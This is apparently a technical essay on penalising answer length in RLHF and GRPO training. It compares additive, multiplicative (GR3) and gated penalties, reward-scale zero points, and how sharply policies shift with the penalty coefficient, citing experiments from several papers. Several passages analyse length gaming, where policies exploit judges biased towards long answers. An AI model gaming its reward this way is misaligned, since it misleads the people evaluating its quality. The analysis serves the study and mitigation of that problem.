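Controlling length lowered the score most in an experiment with GRPO. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write instructions for everyday and technical tasks, such as glazing nuts or selling a share of a flat. The prompt gives a goal, the available resources and the exact number of steps, and asks for one concise sentence per step. An 8-billion-parameter judge model, trained to imitate GPT 5's judgements, compares the answer with a reference procedure from the web. An answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge finds no failure serious enough to stop someone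 reaching the goal, and another 1 if its steps are a correctly numbered list.

A third term rewards an answer for matching the length of the reference. If r is the answer's length divided by the reference's, the term is

- 1, if r is between 0.8 and 1.2
- exp(−5 · (|r − 1| − 0.2)/0.8), otherwise

Here the coefficient, 5, is a decay rate, not a penalty per token. It sets how fast the reward falls when an answer's length is outside the free band, whether the answer is too long or too short. For an answer 53% longer than the reference, the length term falls from 1 to about 0.13. To offset that loss, the extra length would have to raise the chance of passing by 87 percentage points.

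Chang and colleagues compared runs with this term to preliminary runs without it.

| Model | Score before training | Without length reward | With length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 54.4 (130 tokens) | 43.5 (98 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 67.0 (149 tokens) | 48.6 (97 tokens) |

Controlling length shortened the 8B model's answers by 52 tokens and lowered its score by 18 points, nearly two thirds of what it had gained in training. Chang and colleagues regard the lost points as length gaming, and they have evidence that their judge is vulnerable to it. In early tests, rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when they tried to add no new information. In a regression on answers from seven other models, adjusted for topic, number of steps and number of resources, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference multiplied the odds of passing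 by 1.015.

This small effect per point compounds, so the odds grow by a factor of 2.2 over the 53 points that separate the two 8B policies. Applied to the shorter policy's score of 48.6, that factor predicts 67.6 for the longer policy, which actually scored 67.0. For the 4B model, the same calculation predicts 55.7, and the actual score was 54.4. The close match is partly luck, because the regression covered models whose answers were mostly closer to the reference length. Still, the scores fell by about as much as the change in length alone would predict.

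The regression cannot show why longer answers pass more often. Some of the extra words could be useful, because the judge fails procedures that are too vague to follow, such as the paper's example of a recipe that leaves out cooking times and heat settings. When the number of steps is fixed, added tokens have to go into the steps themselves, where they could supply these missing details.

Even so, most of the fall probably comes from removing bias. Under the same judge, GPT 5 scores 68.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 64.3. Taken at face value, the scores would put an 8B model trained for 1,000 steps without the length reward level with GPT 5, which is hard to believe as a measure of how good its instructions were. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as outside judges, confirmed that the length-controlled 8B policy had improved, by 8.8 and 8.0 points respectively. But Chang and colleagues report no outside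 scores for the uncontrolled policies. Human ratings of those policies would show how many of the 18 points reflected real quality.

The same doubt applies to any score that drops when a penalty shortens answers, including the 44% on RLCD. If the judge is biased towards longer answers, as the reward model is, a penalty that works perfectly will look harmful. Among the PPO experiments, the comparison at equal length in *ODIN* best guards against this problem.

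### The missing sweep

Miao and colleagues swept the KL coefficient, β, by training PPO with five values from 0.0001 to 0.5 and comparing each policy with EPPO. On AlpacaFarm, EPPO won 65%, 56%, 51%, 58% and 60% of comparisons as β rose, so PPO did best at 0.01 and worse on either side. On the summaries, the best value was 0.1. The AlpacaFarm curve is fairly flat, with EPPO's win rate varying by 14 points over a 5,000-fold range of β. No comparable sweep shows whether α has a similarly broad optimum in PPO or a narrow one with failed runs at nearby values.

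Newer work with learned reward models has used GRPO. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* penalised length by multiplying the reward by a factor. Lamparth and colleagues came closest to sweeping a plain additive penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted λ from the reward for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and ran four random seeds for each, so this is one of the few experiments here where we can tell an effect from chance. The penalty shortened answers but also changed how confident and accurate they were.

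The experiment tested only λ = 0, 4 and 8, too few settings to show the shape of the relationship, and both nonzero penalties are severe. They equal 0.04 and 0.08 per token in the units of the earlier formulas. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than another needs a 98% predicted chance of being preferred to offset the penalty at λ = 4, and a chance above 99.9% at λ = 8. The experiment did not test milder penalties, between 0 and 4, under which a somewhat better answer could still outscore a shorter one.

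## Does multiplying the reward avoid the problems of subtracting?

An additive penalty charges a useless answer as much per token as an excellent one. If a policy can't solve a problem, it can still raise its shaped reward by giving a shorter wrong answer. A multiplicative penalty takes a share of the reward instead, so an answer that earned nothing has nothing to lose. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* makes the fullest case for this approach. Its method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), gives an answer with L tokens and reward R the shaped reward

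R · 1/(1 + αL/L̄)

where L̄ is the mean length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. This α has no unit, because length enters only as a multiple of the mean. At α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Doubling the length of every answer to a prompt would change nothing, so a problem that needs long answers carries no extra charge.

### How the length signal depends on quality

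GRPO responds to how far each answer's reward lies above or below the average for its prompt. For the plain additive penalty, that difference is

(R − R̄) − α(L − L̄)

where bars mark averages over the group. The length term has the weight α whatever the quality of the answer. If S stands for the GR3 factor, the difference for the multiplicative penalty is

R(S − S̄) + S̄(R − R̄) − Cov(R, S)

The first term contains the length signal, weighted by the answer's own reward. The last term is the same for every answer in the group. The product can be split in other ways, but if two answers have the same reward R, their products always differ by R times the difference between their factors.

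Suppose a good answer scores 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, and each has a 100-token version and a 300-token version. The mean length is 200 tokens. With α = 1/3, the GR3 factor is 0.857 for the short versions and 0.667 for the long ones. The last row of the table uses a subtracted penalty of 0.00086 per token, chosen to separate the two good answers by the same amount as GR3 does.

| | Good, short | Good, long | Bad, short | Bad, long |
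|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Multiplied | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Subtracted | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.01 | −0.16 |

Both penalties favour the short good answer by 0.17. Subtracting also favours the short bad answer by 0.17, but multiplying favours it by only 0.02.

The break-even condition also changes. Under subtraction, a longer answer must gain enough reward per extra token, while under GR3 its reward must be a large enough multiple of the shorter answer's. In the earlier example, where the 120-token answer scores 0.6 and the 240-token answer scores 0.9, the longer one ranks higher as long as α is below 1.5. If it scored more than twice as much as the shorter one, it would rank higher at any α, because the ratio of the two penalty factors never exceeds the ratio of the lengths.

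Multiplying shrinks the length penalty on low-scoring answers, but GRPO weakens this effect. If every answer to a prompt scores 0.1 before the length multiplier is applied, a gap of 0.02 due to length is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The length signal disappears completely only when the reward is exactly 0.

### Results on maths, code and chat

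The GR3 team used GRPO, not PPO. For maths and code, it trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small reasoning model, on verifiable rewards. For chat, it trained Qwen3-8B against a Skywork reward model. The table gives scores, with mean length in tokens in brackets.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard maths) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| MATH500 (easier maths) | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
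| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

The chat results are the most relevant to RLHF. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers, while GR3 left it almost unchanged and scored slightly higher. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores are not corrected for length, so a judge biased towards long answers should have favoured the GRPO policy. GR3 also led on AlpacaEval, which does correct for length. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GR3 matched GRPO's score on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers about 40% shorter. During the chat runs, GR3's answers first grew and then shrank, which fits a penalty that gets stronger as rewards rise.

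Additive penalties did worse in the same paper. The team tried several additive weights, and all of them reduced task reward. A rerun of the group-relative length term from Kimi k1.5 collapsed, so the team did not report its scores. The team blames the additive form, which rewards short answers even when they are wrong.

### Sweeping and calibrating α

Multiplying removes the additive weight, but α still has to be chosen. The team swept it on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the maths model.

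| α | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 (16,531) | 70.8 (9,351) | 83.9 (5,399) |
| 1.00 | 34.9 (6,316) | 75.2 (1,754) | 83.0 (848) |
| 0.50 | 40.5 (7,923) | 82.3 (3,245) | 87.1 (1,705) |
| 0.33 | 45.2 (8,381) | 81.6 (4,153) | 89.3 (2,214) |
| 0.20 | 45.1 (10,174) | 83.0 (4,887) | 88.9 (2,838) |
| 0.10 | 43.2 (10,759) | 83.0 (6,235) | 88.2 (3,419) |
| No penalty (GRPO) | 39.6 (13,054) | 81.9 (9,917) | 85.6 (7,138) |

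At α = 1, the policy shortened its answers too much. Its MATH500 answers shrank to 848 tokens, and its score ended slightly below where it had started. As α fell below 0.33, answers kept getting longer but scores levelled off. Across a tenfold range of α, length changed steadily, and every setting beat the starting model on the two harder tests.

The team chose 0.33 with a rule that it applies in a short calibration phase at the start of training. For each group of answers, it imagines an answer with the group's highest reward, R_max, and average length, and requires that this answer should not fall below the group's average shaped reward:

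R_max/(1 + α) ≥ average shaped reward

It then picks the largest α for which nearly all groups, about 99.9%, meet the condition.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that slight changes in the factor could noticeably redirect training. A small change can move an answer from just above its group's average reward to just below it, so that training discourages the answer instead of encouraging it. *DRPO*, which proposes a different remedy, identifies this reversal as the root cause of the accuracy that reasoning models lose when developers add length rewards to GRPO.

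The team wanted to keep every answer with the top reward from falling below the group's average shaped reward. That is impossible when all the answers to a prompt are correct and differ in length, because the longest then falls below average however small α is. A wrong answer lowers the average. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the average is about 6% below the shaped reward of a typical correct answer. At α = 0.33, a correct answer then falls below average only if it is more than roughly a quarter longer than the mean. Groups in which every answer earns the top reward fail even the looser calibration rule unless all the lengths are equal, so the team drops them from training.

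### Multiplying compared with gating

A gated penalty applies the length term only to correct answers, so it also stops a policy from raising its reward with short wrong answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, multiplying and gating are equivalent, because a wrong answer gets 0 either way and a correct one gets S, which is 1 minus a length penalty of 1 − S. GR3's maths results are therefore results for a gated penalty with a particular length curve, and can't show that multiplying is better than gating.

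Other developers have used a gate for similar reasons. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) trains a separate model to score how concise a solution is, and warns that adding this score to the correctness reward can make length and training collapse. It therefore counts the conciseness score only when the answer is correct. A gate is not always enough, though. When the GR3 team reran a gated method by Arora and Zanette, the method lost accuracy on easier maths problems.

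Learned reward models give graded scores, so a gate needs a threshold for what counts as good. GR3 tested several thresholds in its chat setting, and all of them led to lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the base model's. GR3 attributes this to the jump at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and the long answers from the example above, an answer scoring 0.51 loses 0.33 and drops to 0.18, while one scoring 0.49 keeps all of its reward, so the policy does better by staying just under the threshold.

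The comparison was not quite even, because the gated version deducts 1 − S in full while multiplying deducts only R(1 − S). At the same α, the gate therefore deducts more from any answer above the threshold with R below 1, which may explain some of the excessive shortening.

NVIDIA avoids a fixed threshold by ranking answers within each group. During RLHF for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), answers were getting longer, mostly in the reasoning trace, which the reward model doesn't judge. NVIDIA therefore added a length term that sums to zero across the answers to a prompt, plus a bonus for the shortest answers if their quality is in the top tier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same recipe. Only the bonus is gated on quality, so the zero-sum term, which is additive, still favours short answers even when they are poor.

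### Where is zero?

The argument for multiplying assumes that a reward of 0 means a worthless answer. That holds for a maths checker that gives 1 or 0, but the scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model have no natural zero. Lambert explains that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

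Negative scores are also common. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) describes the usual practice of shifting scores so that human demonstrations average 0, which gives a negative score to any answer that scores below that average.

Multiplying a negative number by a factor below 1 raises it, and a smaller factor raises it more. The next table uses the same four answers and α as before, but first adds a constant to every score.

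| Added to every score | Good, short | Good, long | Bad, short | Bad, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.77 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| +10 | 9.34 | 7.27 | 8.66 | 6.73 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward makes both long versions score higher than their short versions, so the penalty now rewards length, most strongly for the bad answer. Adding 10 makes the short bad answer score higher than the long good one, as does adding any constant above 2.7 in this example. An additive penalty has neither problem, because the constant cancels when two answers are compared.

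The sign problem also affects verifiable rewards of 1 and −1, the scale DAPO uses. With the same factors, a wrong answer would score −0.86 if short and −0.67 if long.

Multiplicative methods therefore have to put the reward on a scale with a meaningful zero. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) scales its answer score to between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by a length factor. It gives badly formatted output a reward of −2 and does not apply the length factor to it. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful reasoning steps by a factor that falls only logarithmically with length, and limits its other penalties so that none can reach zero.

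For chat, GR3 uses a mapping from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. It subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and applies the logistic function:

R = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. It always lies between 0 and 1, and any constant added to both scores cancels.

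Fu and colleagues designed the mapping to stabilise PPO, whose value network learns poorly from very large rewards. The mapping caps the reward and has no length term, but it still limited length. After one epoch of PPO on Gemma2-2B, answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 had an average length of 1,207 with the mapping and 2,008 without it, compared with 899 for the supervised model. The length-controlled win rate against the supervised model was 70.8% with the mapping and 0.1% without it. ODIN's two-output reward, which did well in its own team's tests, reached an average length of 3,672 and a win rate of zero. In PPO, capping the reward can evidently matter more than removing the length bias. The mapping had a smaller effect under GRPO.

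### What the mapping does to the coefficient

The logistic function makes the reward positive, but it also flattens at the top. If the raw scores of two answers differ by 2, how much their rewards differ depends on the reference.

| Scores relative to the reference | Mapped rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | 0.047 and 0.269 | 5.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.731 and 0.953 | 1.3 |
| 5 and 7 | 0.993 and 0.999 | 1.006 |

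If the worse answer has average length and the better one is twice as long, GR3 at α = 0.33 favours the better answer only if its reward is at least 1.25 times the worse one's. This holds in the first two rows of the table but not the third. A policy that improves against a fixed reference moves down the table as it trains, so the same α becomes stricter.

This may be why the chat experiments needed a far smaller coefficient. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* lists α as 0.33 for maths and code but 0.00133 for chat, about 250 times smaller. At 0.00133, doubling a response's length from the average reduces the reward by only 0.13%. That still matters where the mapped rewards are nearly flat, because raising a score from 6 to 7 points above the reference adds just 0.16%. So although GR3's α has no unit, a value that works in one setting can be far too strong in another.

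### An independent test

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), Weng, Bi and colleagues tested GR3 on instruction following, writing and decision support. They trained Qwen3-4B at six values of α, using a relative of GRPO and the same Skywork reward model as the GR3 team. The table shows how much the penalty shortened answers and how much of the quality gain from unpenalised training remained.

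| α | Reduction in length | Quality gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 45% |

Quality fell at every setting. The loss at 0.1 could be chance, since scores varied nearly as much between training seeds, but the loss at 0.3 appeared with all three seeds. NVIDIA's additive term with its gated bonus did about as well as GR3, keeping 75% of the gain with answers 32% shorter. In this test, multiplying the reward had no visible advantage over a well-designed additive penalty.

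The sweep doesn't contradict GR3's chat results, because the sweep's lowest α was 75 times the α the GR3 team used for chat. The set-ups also differed in that Weng and colleagues did not divide advantages by their standard deviation, and they halved the score differences before applying the logistic function so that the function would not flatten.

The calibration rule worked poorly in the test. All six values passed it in at least 99.9% of groups, so a developer who used the rule to pick the largest passing value would have chosen 0.6 or more and lost over half of the quality gain. The choice of reference probably explains this. Weng and colleagues used the group's own median score, which puts half of the mapped rewards at or below 0.5 and the best answer well above the average, so the rule is easy to satisfy. With a fixed reference that the policy has learned to beat, all the rewards are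 close to 1, and the same rule allows only a much smaller α.

Weng and colleagues trace part of the lost quality to answers whose advantage changed sign. They applied GR3 with α = 0.3 to stored answers and counted how often an above-average answer became below-average or the reverse. The sign changed for 5.1% of answers scored by the learned reward model, and for 11.7% on average across that model and two kinds of scoring by a language model. When they converted the same scores to 0s and 1s, the average fell to 0.3%. Graded scores often lie close together, so a small change in the factor can move an answer across the average.

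They then trained with GR3 again but set every reversed advantage to zero. The share of the quality gain that survived rose from 76% to 87% at the same length, so sign reversals account for some of the loss but not all of it.

Their own method applies the length term after computing the advantages. It adds a bonus only to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers. The bonus can't change the sign of an advantage, and adding a constant to the scores doesn't affect the bonus. The bonus shrinks when the good answers differ clearly in quality. With answers 32% shorter, the policy kept 102% of the quality gain, but with a bonus of fixed size it kept only 82%. Their method also has a strength setting, and doubling it reduced the share of the gain kept to 74%, with answers 46% shorter.

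*Think When You Need* (2025) uses raw Bradley–Terry scores and has no coefficient to set. It lowers each answer's score by a fraction of the gap to the next lower score in the group. The fraction is the share of the group's answers that are shorter and score at least as well. Because this fraction is always less than one, a long answer's score stays above the next lower original score, regardless of where zero falls on the scale.

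## Why can a small change in the coefficient cause a large change in behaviour?

A length penalty applies to every token, so its effect compounds. In a fully trained policy, each extra token multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^(−α/β), where α is the length coefficient in reward per token and β is the KL coefficient. With α = 0.0001 and β = 0.01, that factor is 0.99, so 200 extra tokens reduce the answer's relative probability to about 13% of its original value.

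### The optimum with a length penalty

A plain additive length penalty changes PPO's objective for each prompt to

E[R − αL] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's own answers. The optimum keeps the form it has without a length penalty, with R − αL in place of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((R − αL)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert's proof for the version without a length term also works with one. Taking logarithms gives R − αL = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

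β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the formula for π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. In the physicists' version, β is the temperature.

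The penalty enters π* only as (α/β)L, so the effect of α depends on the KL coefficient β. Across the KL coefficients that Miao and colleagues swept, a fixed α would have had 5,000 times as much weight at the lowest β as at the highest. Lowering β also increases the weight on R by the same factor. The value of α at which two answers have equal reward after the penalty therefore doesn't change, but the policy more strongly favours whichever answer has the higher penalised reward.

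To find how mean length responds to α, differentiate log Z. The first derivative is −E[L]/β, and differentiating again gives

dE[L]/dα = −Var(L)/β

The variance here is that of the optimal policy's answers to a single prompt. Differences in length between prompts do not count.

If β is 0.01 and the standard deviation of answer length is 100 tokens, the variance is 10,000 and mean length falls at a rate of 1,000,000 tokens per unit of α. Raising α by 0.0001 therefore shortens answers by about 100 tokens, or one standard deviation. At β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the same change shortens them by about 25 tokens.

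These are first-order estimates. They are exact if lengths are normally distributed, because the penalty then shifts the distribution without changing its width. They are too high if the distribution has many short answers and a long tail. For an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 100 tokens, the same increase in α lowers the mean by 50 tokens, because the variance shrinks as the penalty shortens the tail.

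The mean of R similarly changes at the rate −Cov(R, L)/β as α increases, so each token removed from the mean length lowers mean reward by Cov(R, L)/Var(L). Subtracting a per-token penalty of that size from R would leave a reward uncorrelated with length in the policy's current answers. Because β cancels out of the ratio, it affects how far the policy moves for a given increase in α, but not how much reward is lost per token along the way.

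### A policy with two habits

Large shifts come most easily when a policy has two distinct ways of answering. Suppose it answers a prompt either in 50 tokens, for a reward of 0.6, or in 250 tokens, for a reward of 0.9, and the reference model uses each half the time. The odds of the long answer at the optimum are

(reference odds) × exp((ΔR − αΔL)/β)

where ΔR is the reward gap of 0.3 and ΔL the length gap of 200 tokens. The two habits are equally likely at α = 0.0015. With β = 0.01, raising α from there by 0.0001 multiplies the odds of the long habit by e^(−2), and its share falls from 50% to about 12%.

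| α | Long habit, β = 0.04 | Long habit, β = 0.01 | Mean length, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 | 73% | 98% | 246 |
| 0.0014 | 62% | 88% | 226 |
| 0.0015 | 50% | 50% | 150 |
| 0.0016 | 38% | 12% | 74 |
| 0.0017 | 27% | 2% | 54 |

At the tie, the standard deviation is 100 tokens, as in the earlier calculation, but increasing α to 0.0016 shortens the average answer by 76 tokens, not 100, because answer lengths vary less once the policy mostly gives short answers. Further increases in α then have less effect. Sensitivity is greatest in the middle of the switch from long to short answers and low on both sides. A developer who tested 0.0010 and 0.0012 would see almost no difference and might conclude that the coefficient hardly matters.

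The switching point, where the two habits are equally likely, is

α = (ΔR + β · log(reference odds of the long habit)) / ΔL

The first term is the break-even coefficient. The second adjusts for how often the reference model gives each answer, and it vanishes as β approaches zero. If the reference model gave the long answer only one time in ten, the switching point would fall from 0.0015 to about 0.0014 at β = 0.01 and about 0.0011 at β = 0.04.

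Reducing the long habit from 90% to 10% requires raising α by about 4.4β/ΔL. For these two habits, that is 0.00088 at β = 0.04, 0.00022 at β = 0.01 and 0.000022 at β = 0.001. A larger length gap also reduces the required increase. If the long answer had 2,050 tokens, the increase at β = 0.01 would be 0.000022.

Developers usually tune coefficients by multiplying them, so the transition's width relative to α matters more in practice. When the reference model uses both habits equally, this relative width is 4.4β/ΔR, regardless of the length gap. In the example, it is 59% at β = 0.04, 15% at 0.01 and 1.5% at 0.001. The four values of α that *ODIN* tried with PPO were two to five times apart. Steps of that size could skip the whole transition at any of these settings, and the change in behaviour would look abrupt even though the underlying curve was smooth.

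### Steep slopes and true jumps

As long as β is above zero, the optimum changes continuously with α. The curve may be very steep, but some value of α produces any given mixture of the two habits. At β = 0, the optimum puts all its probability on whichever answer has the higher shaped reward, so its mean length drops abruptly from 250 tokens to 50 when the preferred answer switches. A developer can in principle tell the two cases apart by training at more values of α near the switch, because a steep curve will yield policies that use both habits on the same prompt. The distinction has no practical value if the transition is narrower than the noise between training runs.

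Removing the KL penalty does not always produce a jump. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) considers a reasoning model whose accuracy rises smoothly with length and then levels off. With a fixed penalty α per token, the best length is where the accuracy gained from one more token equals α. If accuracy is 1 − e^(−L/100), the best length is 230 tokens at α = 0.001, and raising α by 10% shortens it by about 10 tokens. For the policy with two habits, at β = 0.01, raising α by 10% from the switching point removes about 90 tokens.

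How abruptly behaviour changes depends on the rewards for answers of intermediate length. On a straight line between the two habits, a 150-token answer would have a reward of 0.75. If it scores below that, it doesn't have the highest shaped reward at any α. Many tasks may have such a gap, for instance where a half-finished derivation is worth less than either a bare answer or a full proof. If the 150-token answer scores 0.82, the policy moves in two steps of 100 tokens, one near α = 0.0008 and the other near 0.0022. If there are useful answers at every length, answer length changes gradually with α.

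Averaging over prompts also smooths the curve, because the policy switches to shorter responses at different values of α for different prompts. If these values are spread evenly between 0.0005 and 0.0025, raising α by 0.0001 within that range switches about 5% of prompts and lowers the overall mean by only 10 tokens, though the responses to those prompts may lose most of their length. The benchmark average can therefore change gradually even when responses to individual questions change abruptly. A sharp fall in the average suggests that many prompts switch at about the same α.

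### Ties and the policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a general account of such jumps. It treats each token as an action whose value is the total future reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), but the best policy may still change sharply.

If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the only best action, whereas a small enough change doesn't affect the unregularised policy if one action is already strictly best. Xu also considers a policy that divides its probability equally among m tied actions. Breaking the tie in favour of one action moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to it, which is half with two actions and 90% with ten.

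The two habits differ little in reward but greatly in behaviour. When α rises from 0.0015 to 0.0016 at β = 0.01, mean length halves, but mean shaped reward falls only from 0.525 to 0.518. Someone watching only the reward curve could easily miss the change in length.

Xu applies the argument directly to length. If the reward depends only on correctness, short and long correct solutions earn the same reward, so even a tiny length penalty makes the shortest correct solution uniquely best. The paper's practical example is L1, a set of reasoning models by Aggarwal and Welleck whose reward falls by 0.0003 for each token of difference between an answer's length and the requested length. The models learned to follow the requested length, but the penalty was not tiny, since a difference of 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3 when a correct answer earns 1. Results at one coefficient also cannot show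 whether behaviour jumps between coefficients.

Entropy regularisation removes the cliff. It adds a bonus for randomness to the objective, weighted by a temperature τ. Xu proves that the probability that moves from some actions to others is then at most

(largest change in any reward) / (2τ(1 − γ))

so small changes in reward can cause only small changes in behaviour. The price is that the policy keeps choosing actions it could know to be worse. A higher temperature gives a stronger guarantee and a more random policy.

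PPO's KL penalty has the same effect, because it contains an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) spells out the identity:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + E[log π_ref]

The second term is a bonus for answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. If a whole answer counts as one action, there is no later reward to discount, and Xu's bound becomes the largest change in reward divided by 2β. Raising α by 0.0001 deducts 0.005 from the reward for the 50-token answer and 0.025 from the reward for the 250-token one. Only the difference between these deductions matters, so the effect is the same as moving each reward by 0.01 in opposite directions. At β = 0.01 the bound is 50 percentage points, and the actual shift was 38. At β = 0.001 the same change in α gives a bound above 100 points, which places no limit on the shift.

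For the same reason, a proof that the optimum cannot collapse does not guarantee that training will sample every answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that a KL-regularised optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability, provided the reference model does. But at β = 0.01, an answer whose shaped reward is 0.3 below its rival's has odds of e^(−30), which is too low for any training run to sample it.

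Xu also reports experiments that perturb the reward model and the training prompts, though none concern length. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles text and images on three kinds of prompt (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Two runs differed only in what the paper calls a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet their policies scored quite differently on safety and human-value benchmarks. A third run used the first run's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Its scores also differed markedly from the first run's.

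These results fit the theory but do not test it closely. The paper does not quantify the modification to the reward model and reports no repeat runs, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap. The runs also used KL regularisation with a coefficient of 0.001, which makes the optimum continuous in theory but possibly very steep. Xu acknowledges that the framework still lacks systematic empirical tests.

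Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested this more directly in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured records of events into English sentences. Most sentences had a shorter and a longer phrasing, such as one without and one with an optional "that", and both counted as correct. They varied the length penalty with the KL coefficient at either 0 or 0.04, using three random seeds.

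With neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the share of short phrasings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. Both phrasings earned the same reward, so which one the policy learned to use was down to chance. With any positive length penalty and no KL penalty, the policy learned to use the short phrasing almost every time, whatever the seed. With the KL penalty in place, the share of short phrasings rose more gradually as the length penalty increased. The theory implies this pattern when two phrasings are exactly tied in reward before any penalty.

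Clark and colleagues studied a choice between phrasings that differ by a few tokens, not the length of whole answers. GRPO may also have strengthened the effect, since advantage normalisation can magnify a tiny penalty when the answers' rewards are otherwise equal. Exact ties are probably rarer with a learned reward model, whose graded scores differ slightly between answers. But near-ties are enough for a small change in the coefficient to cause a large change in behaviour if the gap in shaped reward is small compared with β.

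### How closely trained policies follow the formula

The optimum π* is the policy that unlimited training would reach if the model could represent any distribution. PPO may stop well short of it. Lambert contrasts direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and moves directly toward the solution that β defines, with reinforcement learning, which bases each update on the latest batch of answers. A short run may have too few updates for α to have much effect, so the measured shift can be much smaller than Var(L)/β implies.

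Results from varying β offer a rough check, because β controls how strongly the policy responds to any preference in the reward, including a preference for length. *Loose lips sink ships* compared two PPO policies trained to summarise Reddit posts without a length penalty. The average summary length was 51 with β = 0.05 and 220 with β = 0, though the paper does not give the unit. The shorter summaries won 58% to 42% in GPT-4's evaluation.

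The difference is in the direction the formula implies, and its size shows how much the KL penalty alone can affect length. But the 2023 comparison has only two points, one with the penalty switched off, so it cannot show how steep the curve is between them.

To first order, a reward that favours length adds Cov(R, L)/β tokens to the reference model's average length, so tripling β should cut the added length to a third. When Singhal and colleagues raised β from 0.04 to 0.12, the added length on WebGPT fell from 130 tokens to 20, below the predicted 43. On RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 tokens to 38, instead of falling to the predicted 12. The first-order formula evidently cannot predict the length of a particular PPO policy after 150 to 200 steps, even where it correctly predicts the direction of the change.

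A policy can also keep its old behaviour because it explores too little. The optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so answers that start out rare tend to stay rare. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a structural limit of KL-regularised training with verifiable rewards, which strengthens a model's existing habits and suppresses unusual ones. If the reference model gives the 50-token answer only once in 10,000 attempts and β = 0.01, the formula puts the switching point at about α = 0.00196, above which short answers should dominate. But a batch with eight answers to the prompt would contain a short one less than 0.1% of the time, and PPO cannot reinforce an answer it never samples. The policy might therefore keep giving long answers even when α is above the switching point.

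What a policy has already unlearned also matters. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, in an idealised setting with exact gradients. In that setting, the KL penalty must be weak for the policy to improve much, but a weak penalty starts to pull the policy back only after the probability of the best answers has fallen exponentially. The analysis does not include length penalties, but the same mechanism could make the effect of α depend on the order in which a run uses different values. If a heavy penalty has reduced long answers to one in 10,000, lowering α restores them in the optimal policy, but the trained policy may not recover them because it rarely samples one to learn from.

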